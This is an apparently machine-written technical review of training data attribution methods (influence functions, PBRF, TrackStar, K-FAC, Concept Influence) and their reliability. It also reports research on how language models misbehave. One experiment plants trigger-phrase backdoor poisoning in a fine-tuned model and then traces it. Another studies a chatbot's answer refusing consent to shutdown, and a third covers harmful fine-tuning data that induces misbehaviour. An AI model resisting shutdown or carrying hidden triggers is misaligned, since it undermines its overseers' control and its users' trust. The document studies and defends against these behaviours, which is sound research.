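Influence scores often fail to predict what happens when someone retrains a deep network. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) breaks the disagreement into five parts by changing the retraining procedure step by step until it matches what the influence formula computes. Three of the parts, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps, arise because the formula estimates something other than the result of retraining. The other two, linearization error and solver error, are inaccuracies in the estimate itself.

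### From retraining to the formula

Retraining from scratch is a cold start because it begins with random parameters. Influence functions describe behavior near the trained parameters, so they are closer to a warm start, which removes the example and continues training from those parameters. In logistic regression with a penalty on the weights, cold and warm starts end at the same minimum. A network with more parameters than examples has many minima, and the one training reaches depends on where it starts.

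The warm-start gap appears even in a model with two weights. Suppose the output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, both weights start at zero, and we train on example A, with input (1, 0) and target 1, and example B, with input (0, 1) and target 1. Both weights end at 1. If we remove B and retrain from scratch, $w_2$ stays at zero, so the prediction for a test input of (0, 1) falls from 1 to 0. If we remove B and continue from the trained weights, nothing changes, because the network already fits A perfectly. B's influence score is also zero, because the gradient of its loss is zero at the trained weights, even though the test prediction depends entirely on B.

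The proximity gap arises because damping penalises distance from the trained parameters, while continued training does not. In a direction with curvature 0.001, a damping of 0.001 halves the estimated movement.

The non-convergence gap appears because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. If we then remove an example and continue training, the result combines the effect of the removal with the effect of training for longer. Suppose we fit a line through the origin to the points (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2), whose best slope is 1.167, and stop training at a slope of 1. If we remove (1, 2) and continue, the slope stays at 1, which is the best slope for the other two points, so we would see no effect in a retraining test. But further training on all three points would have raised the slope to 1.167, so removing the point lowered the final slope by 0.167.

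To take out the effect of longer training, Bae and colleagues replace the training loss with one that the present network already minimises. Let $\theta^s$ be the trained parameters, and let $\varepsilon$ be the weight taken away from example $z$, which is $1/n$ for complete removal. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is

$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_i D_i\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\theta^s)\big) \;-\; \varepsilon\,\ell(z;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2 .$$

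The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the loss at output $a$ lies above its tangent at output $b$:

$$D_i(a,b) = \ell_i(a)-\ell_i(b)-\nabla\ell_i(b)\cdot(a-b).$$

For squared loss this is $\tfrac12(a-b)^2$, so the network's current outputs replace the training targets. The second term of the PBRF increases the network's loss on $z$, and the last term is the damping.

These are the changes in slope for the three points when training stops at 1, with no damping:

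| Point removed | Continued training | Continued training, minus the effect of training longer | PBRF | Influence formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.200 | +0.033 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | −0.167 | −0.200 | −0.167 |
| (2, 2) | +0.500 | +0.333 | 0 | 0 |

For (1, 2), the difference between −0.200 and −0.167 is linearization error, which arises here from ignoring the curvature lost when the point is removed. For (2, 2), the PBRF is zero because a slope of 1 already fits that point, even though the point would hold the slope down if training continued. So the PBRF describes how the partly trained network responds in its current state, rather than just subtracting the effect of longer training.

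Solver error arises because LiSSA and similar methods only approximate the solution of the linearized problem, for instance when they stop early.

### How large each part is

Bae and colleagues trained a range of models, then removed 20 random training examples one at a time and ran every version of the procedure. The cold-start runs reused the original starting parameters and batch order. The table gives the average distance between the outputs of networks from successive versions, measured on the training data. Outputs have different scales, so the distances are comparable only within a row.

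| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.43 | 5.39 | 3.75 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.4 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
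| VGG13, MNIST | 7.39 | 4.87 | 8.60 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

The two kinds of error are tiny in the convolutional networks. They are larger in the two-layer transformer, but still only about 5% of the total. The largest part of the transformer's total is the non-convergence gap, probably because training stopped after ten epochs to avoid overfitting.

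Small distances don't prove that the scores are accurate. Removing one example under the PBRF may hardly move the network at all, and then any two estimates that stay near the trained parameters will be close together. Correlations are better evidence because they ignore scale. These compare influence scores with the change in test loss on MNIST, with the Pearson correlation first and the Spearman correlation second:

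| Network | PBRF | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

With 20 examples, a Spearman correlation must exceed about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance, and all the cold-start values are well below that. Agreement with the PBRF is strong, although LeNet's lower Spearman correlation suggests that a few large effects account for much of its 0.93.

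Bae and colleagues also tried a simpler correction for longer training. They continued training twice, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference. On four fully connected networks, the Pearson correlation between this difference and the influence scores was 0.52 to 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for an ordinary warm start and 0.85 to 0.98 for the PBRF. Longer training therefore explains much of the mismatch with warm-start retraining, but not all of it.

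In further tests on a fully connected network, stronger weight decay reduced every part of the disagreement. Heavier damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearization error and widened the warm-start gap. Depth had no strong effect, contrary to what Basu and colleagues had found.

### Who would want the PBRF?

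Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions aren't fragile, and that they accurately estimate the PBRF instead of the effect of retraining. This claim has some substance because the PBRF is defined separately from the influence formula. It can be computed by ordinary training on the modified loss, so the influence scores could have failed to match it. Without a separate definition the claim would be empty, since any formula is accurate for whatever quantity it computes.

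Comparing influence scores with the PBRF is most helpful to people who develop faster approximations. If the correlation is poor, they know to improve their solver, which they couldn't conclude from a poor correlation with retraining.

The PBRF could also help a developer debugging a finished model find examples that conflict with everything else the model has learned. In a test on MNIST with 10% of the labels randomly replaced, checking the 20% of images with the highest PBRF self-influence found more than 80% of the mislabelled ones. Influence functions did about as well. But TracIn's self-influence, which adds up squared gradient lengths, also finds mislabelled examples in similar tests, so this result is weak evidence that debugging requires the PBRF in particular.

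The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) doesn't help predict whether a classifier would still answer "cat" after retraining without certain photographs. In the two-weight network, the PBRF for example B is zero, but retraining without B destroys the prediction. The same can be true of a photograph that the network has learned perfectly.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* points out that when a model is trained in several stages, influence functions computed on the combined data assume that the final parameters are optimal for every stage. The PBRF avoids this assumption by treating the network's current outputs as optimal, but it still can't show what the network learned in the first stage and kept.

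### Why predictions get worse as training continues

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examine five assumptions behind influence scores and ask which ones cause the scores to fail.

| Assumption | Their finding |
|---|---|
| The loss is convex | Unnecessary. If the Hessian is invertible, the reweighted loss has a stationary point near the old one, and the usual formula approximates it. |
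| The Hessian is safely invertible | Often false, but one can restrict the calculation to directions with large curvature. |
| The path of training doesn't matter | False for influence functions, since retraining may not end at that nearby point. |
| Effects of separate steps add up | False for TracIn, which ignores how one step changes later ones. Unrolling supplies the missing term. |
| Parameters change linearly with an example's weight | Increasingly false as training continues. |

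In one ResNet, the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian was about −5, so typical regularisation of around 0.0001 couldn't make the matrix positive definite. Keeping only the directions of largest curvature makes the inverse more stable because it avoids dividing by numbers near zero. But it also discards the low-curvature directions, to which the inverse Hessian gives the most weight.

The assumption of linear change is the one that Schioppa and colleagues consider a real limit. They compare two training runs that differ only in a small weight $\varepsilon$ on some examples. With $S$ as the sum of the learning rates over all $T$ steps, they prove that

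$$\|\theta_{\varepsilon,T}-\theta_{0,T}\| \;\le\; C\,\varepsilon\,S\,\big(1+e^{2AS}\big).$$

The constant $C$ limits how much the extra weight changes the gradients, and $A$ limits how fast the losses and gradients vary with the parameters.

The exponential comes from directions where the loss curves downward. A gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies a small difference between two runs by $1-\eta\sigma$ in a direction with curvature $\sigma$. With a step size of 0.01, 100 steps shrink the difference to 0.6% of its original size if the curvature is 5, and make it 130 times as large if the curvature is −5.

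An upper bound can be much larger than the actual distance, so Schioppa and colleagues measured the distances directly. They took partly trained models, gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training with identical batches. For BERT on film-review sentences and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the distance did grow exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

A huge derivative usually means that the linear approximation holds only for extremely small changes in weight, and removing an example is a change of fixed size, which may be too large. Exponential growth alone doesn't invalidate the derivative, which would still be correct if the distance were exactly $\varepsilon$ times some huge number.

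In a second experiment, Schioppa and colleagues measured how this affects influence scores. They computed the scores at a checkpoint for 32 training and 16 test examples. They then lowered each training example's weight in turn, continued training, and compared the scores with the changes in test loss after every step. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then quickly dropped and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it started lower and declined steadily. The batches were the same in every run, so random batch order can't explain the decline.

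The scores become less accurate over time. Schioppa and colleagues describe this as fading influence, but the models themselves move further apart. The result also applies to scores computed at the starting checkpoint, which contain no information about later steps. MAGIC differentiates through those steps, and its scores remained accurate over hundreds of them when training was smooth enough.

If scores are reliable for only a few steps, one can still use them for changes that take only a few steps. Schioppa and colleagues propose this for correcting a wrong prediction:

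1. Find the 50 training examples that most support the wrong prediction.
2. Change their labels to the correct label for the test case.
3. Fine-tune on them, together with ordinary training batches, for at most 50 steps.

A variant instead fine-tunes on the 50 examples that most oppose the wrong prediction, with their labels unchanged. On the film-review sentences, both versions did much better than relabelling random examples from the wrongly predicted class. On CIFAR-10, relabelling the supporting images improved the success rate by only 2% on average over relabelling random ones, and took 6% fewer steps. The variant didn't work there, because only 54% of the opposing images had the test image's correct label.

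Relabelling can teach the model false labels, since a training image that supports a wrong answer of "cat" may well show a cat. Schioppa and colleagues therefore also checked how many predictions on 50 other test examples stayed the same, though 50 is a small sample for detecting side effects.

### Two runs on the same data

Retraining results are uncertain because two runs on identical data give different networks. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) found that influence functions, Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos, TracIn and representer points all give unstable scores, with influence functions extremely unstable. They also found that the retraining results researchers use as a gold standard were equally unstable, and criticised the tests of Hanawa and colleagues for the same reason. They suggested judging methods by how well those methods find deliberately poisoned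 training examples.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often the effect of removing an example stands out from this variation. They used training sets small enough to test every example: 150 MNIST digits from three classes, and 500 CIFAR-10 images. For each example, they trained ten networks with it and ten without it, and kept five late checkpoints from each run. They then computed a p-value for every pair of training and test images, which is low if the effect is consistent across runs. These are the averages for leave-one-out retraining:

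| Data and network | What varied between runs | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two-layer convolutional | Batch order | 0.025 |
| MNIST, two-layer convolutional | Starting parameters | 0.331 |
| MNIST, three-layer convolutional | Batch order | 0.370 |
| MNIST, vision transformer | Batch order | 0.786 |
| CIFAR-10, two-layer convolutional | Batch order | 0.487 |
| CIFAR-10, two-layer convolutional | Starting parameters | 0.692 |

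Only the smallest network, trained on the easiest data from fixed starting parameters, showed clear effects for most pairs. If removal had no effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of about 0.5, so values such as 0.786 suggest this test is too cautious. The p-values are more useful for comparing settings than as probabilities.

Grad-Cos scores were much more stable than the effects they are supposed to estimate, with a p-value of 0.003 on MNIST when the starting parameters varied. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. Two runs can give an example similar scores even though removing it has a different effect in each run.

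Even when averaged over runs, none of the scores in that setting correlated with the average leave-one-out effects, but they did correlate with the effect of one additional training step on the example. This supports the view that gradient-based scores describe a small local change to a finished network, whereas retraining changes the whole training path.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attributions only for pairs with consistent effects, which were rare but present in most experiments. This advice is sensible for testing methods but almost circular in ordinary use, because retraining often enough to identify such a pair also reveals the effect. The spread of scores across several networks trained on the full data may offer a way around this, since it tracked the spread of the true effects for every method except Grad-Cos.

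Random variation may also account for part of the warm-start gap. Bae and colleagues fixed the starting parameters and batch order, but Schioppa and colleagues found in experiments that even matched runs can diverge exponentially after a small change. So a network retrained without one example may differ from the original about as much as one trained with a new seed.

### Attribution for a distribution of models

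Training can give a different network every time, so *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines an example's influence as the difference between the distribution of outputs from networks trained with the example and the distribution from networks trained without it. One can measure this difference by the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is the typical distance that outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other.

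Suppose half of all training runs on the full data give a photograph a 0.4 probability of being a cat, and the other half give it 0.6. Without one training image, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The mean is 0.5 in both cases, so a score based on the change in the mean is zero. But the training image makes the prediction much more consistent between runs. Removing it raises the variance from 0.01 to 0.16, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.3.

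Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression problem. Removing one point shifted the average prediction most, while removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions far more uncertain. On MNIST, they used influence functions to choose images whose removal would reduce the variation between runs, and the variation fell when they retrained without those images. A method's linear datamodeling score can't reflect how well it finds such images, because the score measures only changes in the mean.

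To estimate these distributions without retraining for every example, they train networks on the full data and shift each one by its estimated response to the removal. Unrolling can supply the response. Let $r_t$ be the sensitivity of the parameters at step $t$ to taking weight away from an example with gradient $g$. With full-batch gradient descent, it follows

$$r_{t+1} = (I-\eta H_t)\,r_t + \eta\, g .$$

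The response $r$ stops changing when $H r = g$, so $r = H^{-1}g$, which is the influence function. With one parameter, a curvature of 2, a gradient of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the response goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, and eventually settles at 0.5.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for random batches and non-convex losses. Their proof assumes that the learning rate decays suitably, training converges fast enough to a local minimum, and the example's gradient has no component in perfectly flat directions at that minimum. Without the last condition, the response would keep growing by $\eta g$ at every step along a flat direction. Under these assumptions, unrolling converges to the influence function plus a component in the flat directions that depends on the training history. If training ends at a saddle point instead, the response diverges.

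On the concrete dataset, the correlation between unrolling's predictions and those of influence functions rose to about 90% late in training. The part in the flat directions hardly affected the outputs.

This justifies influence functions in deep learning better than assuming a unique minimum does. But the theorem shows only that two first-order estimates agree, and both can be wrong about removal. In the two-weight network, slightly reducing B's weight only slows training, and $w_2$ still ends at 1, so unrolling converges to a response of zero, just like the influence function. Removing B completely leaves $w_2$ at 0, which can't be predicted from any derivative at full weight.

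### Different questions, computed exactly

Influence scores and retrained networks can disagree without either being wrong, and the clearest evidence comes from a model where approximation hardly matters. Li and colleagues trained logistic regression on 20,000 FashionMNIST images, with a penalty that gives the loss a single minimum, and solved for that minimum almost to machine precision. They then changed one part of the question at a time and compared the resulting rankings of 1,000 training images.

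| Change in the question | Kendall's tau | Overlap of the top 5% | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin instead of loss | 0.747 | 93% | 82% |
| Raw class score instead of loss | 0.408 | 79% | 57% |
| Large extra weight (0.1) instead of removal | 0.771 | 59% | 75% |
| Five training steps instead of one | 0.957 | 91% | 99% |
| Re-optimising instead of one step | 0.043 | 38% | 52% |

Even the signs of the one-step and re-optimised scores agreed only about half the time, as they would by chance. The re-optimised scores come from the inverse Hessian with a damping of 0.01. Damping moves them towards the one-step ranking, so it can't be the source of the disagreement.

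The rankings still share 38% of their top images, compared with 5% for two random rankings. Someone who looks only at the highest-scoring examples would therefore see less disagreement than the overall correlation implies.

A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 gave a similar result, with a tau of 0.058 between one step and re-optimisation. The rankings from removal and extra weight were also unrelated, with a tau between −0.05 and 0.06. The two effects had the same sign for only 5% to 11% of the images, far less often than by chance. The non-convergence gap is a likely reason. If re-optimising an unfinished network shifts the test loss in the same direction whichever image's weight changes, then reversing the sign for removal makes nearly all the signs disagree.

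Li and colleagues also show that how well influence scores find wrong labels depends on which measure of the network's output they use. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, then checked how many of the 10% of images that each method rated most harmful were mislabelled. With TracIn, 54% were mislabelled when the scores estimated effects on the loss on trusted images, and 83% when they estimated effects on the correct class's logit. With LiSSA, switching from the loss to the logit lowered the share from 65% to 49%, but using the margin raised it to 78%. No measure was best for both methods, and the researchers needed to know which labels were wrong to find out which measure worked best for each.

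In another test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions. They had poisoned 500 of these to teach the model to answer wrongly when a prompt contained both a certain context and a trigger phrase. The attack worked on 80.9% of such prompts. When they used TracIn to score the training examples by their effect on the loss over the whole response, half of the top 500 were poisoned. Scoring by the effect on the wrong answer's raw score raised that to 84%. Removing the top 500 from this second ranking and fine-tuning again cut the attack's success rate to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% after removing exactly the poisoned examples.

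## What high-scoring documents have in common with a language model's output

Li and colleagues could count the poisoned examples in each ranking because they had planted them. Nobody knows which training examples shaped an ordinary answer from a language model trained on billions of tokens. Reading the top-ranked passages is a poor way to find out, because a passage can look relevant just by sharing a few words with the answer, and one that looks unrelated may have influenced it.

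### Scoring a corpus for one answer

For a language model, the test case is a query, which consists of a prompt and a completion. In "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA", the completion is "USA", and the query's gradient comes from the loss on that completion alone. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, put this gradient and that of each training passage through the same steps in a method called TrackStar:

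1. Divide each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, which the optimiser recorded during training.
2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers with random directions.
3. Multiply by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ is a curvature matrix estimated from compressed gradients.
4. Divide by the length, so that the dot product of the two results is a cosine.

The curvature matrix is a mixture,

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{queries}} + (1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}},$$

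with $\lambda$ at 0.9 or 0.99. The part from the queries reduces the weight of gradient directions that many queries share, such as those from the words "is located in the following country".

Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, which contains 160 billion tokens of English web text, and scored all 365 million passages in it. The compressed gradients take up 87 terabytes but can be reused for every new query. Most other studies score only a sample of the corpus.

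In 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* used EK-FAC to extend influence functions from networks with 300 million parameters to language models with up to 52 billion. One query was a chatbot's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the highest-scoring passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but were about subjects like coalition politics in Israel. For the largest model, they included a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer regrets that the crew can't stay, and a story about a man close to dying of thirst. Influence still fell to nearly zero when key phrases came in the reverse order. The researchers compared their scores with the PBRF instead of retraining, so we don't know whether the models would have answered differently if trained without these passages.

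### Stating a fact and making it more likely

Chang and colleagues used 5,415 facts to compare TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. For each fact, they took the reciprocal of the rank of the first passage that states it (1 for first place, 0.5 for second), then averaged these scores. They also ran a "tail-patch" test, in which they trained the model for one extra step on a top-ranked passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer.

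| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Fact stated in top ten | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Text embeddings | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

The dot product nearly fails because long, irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients. The number of candidates also matters. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 when it picked from about 300 sentences per fact, but 0.001 when it picked from 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

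Keyword search is much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar finds raise the probability of the answer more. On the Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's top ten raised it by 0.90%, compared with 0.52% for the sentences known to state the fact. This is good evidence that a passage can affect an answer without containing it.

The tail-patch test favours gradient methods because the effect of one more training step is close to what they estimate. It may underrate the passages from which the model originally learned a fact, because well-fitted passages have small gradients. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checked the test against full retraining without the top-ranked samples and describes it as a meaningful measure.

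For facts that appeared 100 to 1,000 times in C4, close to 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of a name in it. Asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the name, in which case texts about other people with that name would be a real cause of the answer. Other results were noise, such as the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded, which was an advertisement for a podcast about comics.

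### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared factual questions with simple mathematics. They used EK-FAC influence functions on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to score 5 million documents for 40 queries of each kind. They then searched the top 500 documents for each query to see if they contained the answer.

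| Model | Answer found, factual queries | Answer found, reasoning queries |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The top documents for the reasoning queries often explained a method. For the 20 queries that asked for the slope of a line through two points, a document that calculates slopes in code or with a formula appeared in the top 100 for 16 queries with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document's score for one slope query tended to predict its score for another with different numbers, while most pairs of factual queries had unrelated scores. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from many documents instead of retrieving answers from a few.

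The documents containing the answers may lie outside the sample of 5 million. Ruis and colleagues have a fair reply to this objection for arithmetic, where for 13 of the 20 queries they found answers to individual steps in documents that were in the sample but not in the top 500. The reply is weaker for slopes and equations, where they found only three such steps.

The answers within a task look alike, which could also explain the correlations. Control queries that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly showed no correlation, although some of the effect did seem to come from the format of the steps. Code was unusually common among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents, so the rankings don't show that code helps on balance. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern for worked examples when they studied arithmetic.

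Ruis and colleagues checked their scores by retraining, but only for fine-tuning. Removing the highest-scoring documents reduced accuracy more than removing random documents or those chosen by gradient similarity.

### Removing a feature and retraining

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a controlled test for pretraining. They chose features of the training text that they could find and delete, then proceeded as follows:

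1. Remove the sentences that contain a particular grammatical feature or fact.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on what remains, starting from the same parameters.
3. Keep the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. Score the full model's training sentences for these queries, and count how many of the top ten come from the removed set.

The GPT-2-type models had up to 356 million parameters and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. Each grammar query pairs a correct sentence with a nearly identical wrong one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each training sentence by its score for the correct version minus its score for the wrong one, which should cancel the effect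 of whatever the two versions share.

These are the results for 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns show the share of the top ten that came from the removed sentences.

| Feature | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy after removal | Cosine | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
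| "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

For facts, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For a second model, trained on Wikipedia, the highest share was 26%. All the sentences removed for facts made up only 1.2% of the Wikipedia corpus, so these shares are probably still far above chance.

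Removing the relevant sentences didn't always destroy the ability. On the grammar queries, the model did little or no better than guessing (50%) with reflexives such as "himself", but it still handled "there are few" well. One likely reason is that the filter missed some relevant sentences. It caught 78% of them in a manual check. Removing facts lowered accuracy by only three to four percentage points.

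The Wikipedia model lost 261 facts after the removal but gained 158 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to less competition between answers. Without sentences about Warsaw, for instance, the model can predict "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. But the two models also differed in the order of their training data, and each was trained only once. Some of the 261 losses may therefore be random, and even a perfect attribution method would not trace those to the removed sentences.

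### Keyword search and curvature

All of BM25's top ten results for reflexives came from the removed set, but this is weak evidence of how the model learned them. The correct and wrong sentences differ only in the reflexive, so subtracting their BM25 scores amounts to searching for "himself". The filter had identified reflexives by their word forms, so every sentence with "himself" counts as a hit.

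BM25 matched the best gradient method on questions like "Which girls ran?" and did worse on everything else. For facts, the subtraction leaves only the answer, so a search for "France" scores a sentence that mentions only France similarly to one that mentions both Paris and France. BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked facts by the correct sentence only. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that comparisons between BM25 and gradient methods also conflict across other benchmarks.

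K-FAC was the most consistent gradient method. It came first on all four grammatical features and close behind TrackStar on facts. The cosine, which uses no curvature matrix, was the weakest except on "Which girls ran?", where TrackStar did much worse. This may be because of how TrackStar treats directions that the queries share. Its approach helps when each query is about a different fact, but when all the queries test the same grammatical feature, the shared directions may include the feature itself.

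### Short fragments and long repetitions

Many of the top sentences for facts were fragments. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 22% had no finite verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these fragments named the correct place or person. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high scores to dividing by gradient length, which all three of their gradient methods do.

To see how this happens, suppose each token adds a vector of length 1 to a sentence's gradient. The vectors for tokens that name something in the fact point in the same direction as the query's gradient, and all the others are perpendicular to it and to each other.

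| Training text | Relevant tokens | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment of 4 tokens | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Sentence of 24 tokens | 2 | 2 | 0.39 |

The full sentence mentions both parts of the fact and has the larger dot product, but the fragment has the higher cosine because it contains little else. Without normalisation, long passages dominate instead, as they did for Chang and colleagues.

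Normalising doesn't solve the problem of repetition either. The model wrongly completed the query "Présent is in the following language" with "English", and one of TrackStar's top passages for it was a web page that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in" followed by lists of languages that all included English. Fifty copies of a phrase give a gradient that points in about the same direction as the gradient from one copy, so dividing by the gradient's length doesn't lower the score. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* scores each token separately and combines only the highest scores in a document, which improved its results.

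### When indirect evidence is a real cause

The scores may be better than these percentages suggest. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of K-FAC's other top results for grammar were related to the feature. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but a model could learn from it that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns, which would help it prefer "himself" to "herself".

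Retraining without the removed sentences can show that those sentences mattered, but not that the others didn't, so the share of true causes in the top ten could be well above 30%. For facts, the filter also deleted sentences that mentioned only one part of the fact if that part was rare enough, but the count treated these sentences as misses. On the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten mentioned one part of the fact and only 19% mentioned both.

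Other experiments give mixed support to the idea that models learn from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Misra and Mahowald (2024), who removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training text and found that models still learned the pattern from related phrases. They also cite Oba and colleagues (2024), who inserted invented words into training sentences and found that models learned how to use them with reflexives from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

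Two of Sindlinger and colleagues' results suggest that resemblance explains part of the scores. When K-FAC did retrieve a sentence with a reflexive, it was the same reflexive as in the query 96% of the time. For reflexives and "Which girls ran?", K-FAC found the removed sentences only slightly more often for queries that the model had learned from them than for other queries. If the scores mainly reflected causes, that difference should be large. Deleting the "his knee" sentences as well and retraining would be a direct test, but they didn't try this.

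### Asking about a concept instead of an answer

A single answer contains many details that have nothing to do with the behaviour someone wants to explain. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore replace the loss on the answer with the strength of a concept inside the model. They represent the concept, for instance "evil", by a direction $v$ in the activations $a$ of one layer. The score of a training example is

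$$-\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^\top H^{-1} g_i,$$

which is positive if training on the example strengthens the concept.

In one test, a fine-tuned model was asked about revenge. It advised using a weapon and commented on identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions identified groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence identified groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

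Kowal and colleagues tested their method by fine-tuning two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on normal examples mixed with harmful ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, that can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Then they removed the examples with the highest scores and fine-tuned again. Removing examples by either kind of influence score reduced the bad behaviour, and Concept Influence did so more effectively on all four datasets.

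A much simpler method takes the dot product of $v$ with the training example's activations. It needs no gradients and scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds. The simple method sometimes failed when the harmful examples were unlike the test questions, for instance when they contained errors in school mathematics. But it did best on a real collection of conversations with assistants. A model fine-tuned on the 5% it rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on the full set, and its harmfulness score was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3.

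These are good results for filtering data, but they concern a trait chosen in advance. They don't show which examples led the model to mention identity checks, and the texts about law that ordinary influence functions score highly may well have affected that part of the answer.

### Rewriting influential examples

Deleting high-scoring examples works less well when the behaviour is spread through ordinary data. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues studied when language models decline to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that should most help or harm this behaviour, then fine-tuned four models again after deleting these examples or doubling their weight, changing 2.5% of the data each time. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in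 the wrong direction.

Luo and colleagues then kept the same questions and rewrote the responses. Replacing the responses with statements that the question can't be answered made the models decline more often, and replacing them with attempts to answer made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

Rewriting an example's response can reverse the sign of its score, just as changing a label can. Examples at both ends of the ranking tended to involve unanswerable questions, so the scores seem to have been useful for finding relevant questions even where they failed to predict the effect of deleting an example.

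Kowal and colleagues may have had more success with deletion because half of their data taught the harmful behaviour. In an ordinary dataset, many other examples can teach the same thing as the deleted ones.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on refusals of harmful requests, but the results were less clear. The unmodified model scored 0.792 on one benchmark of such requests, where a higher score is safer.

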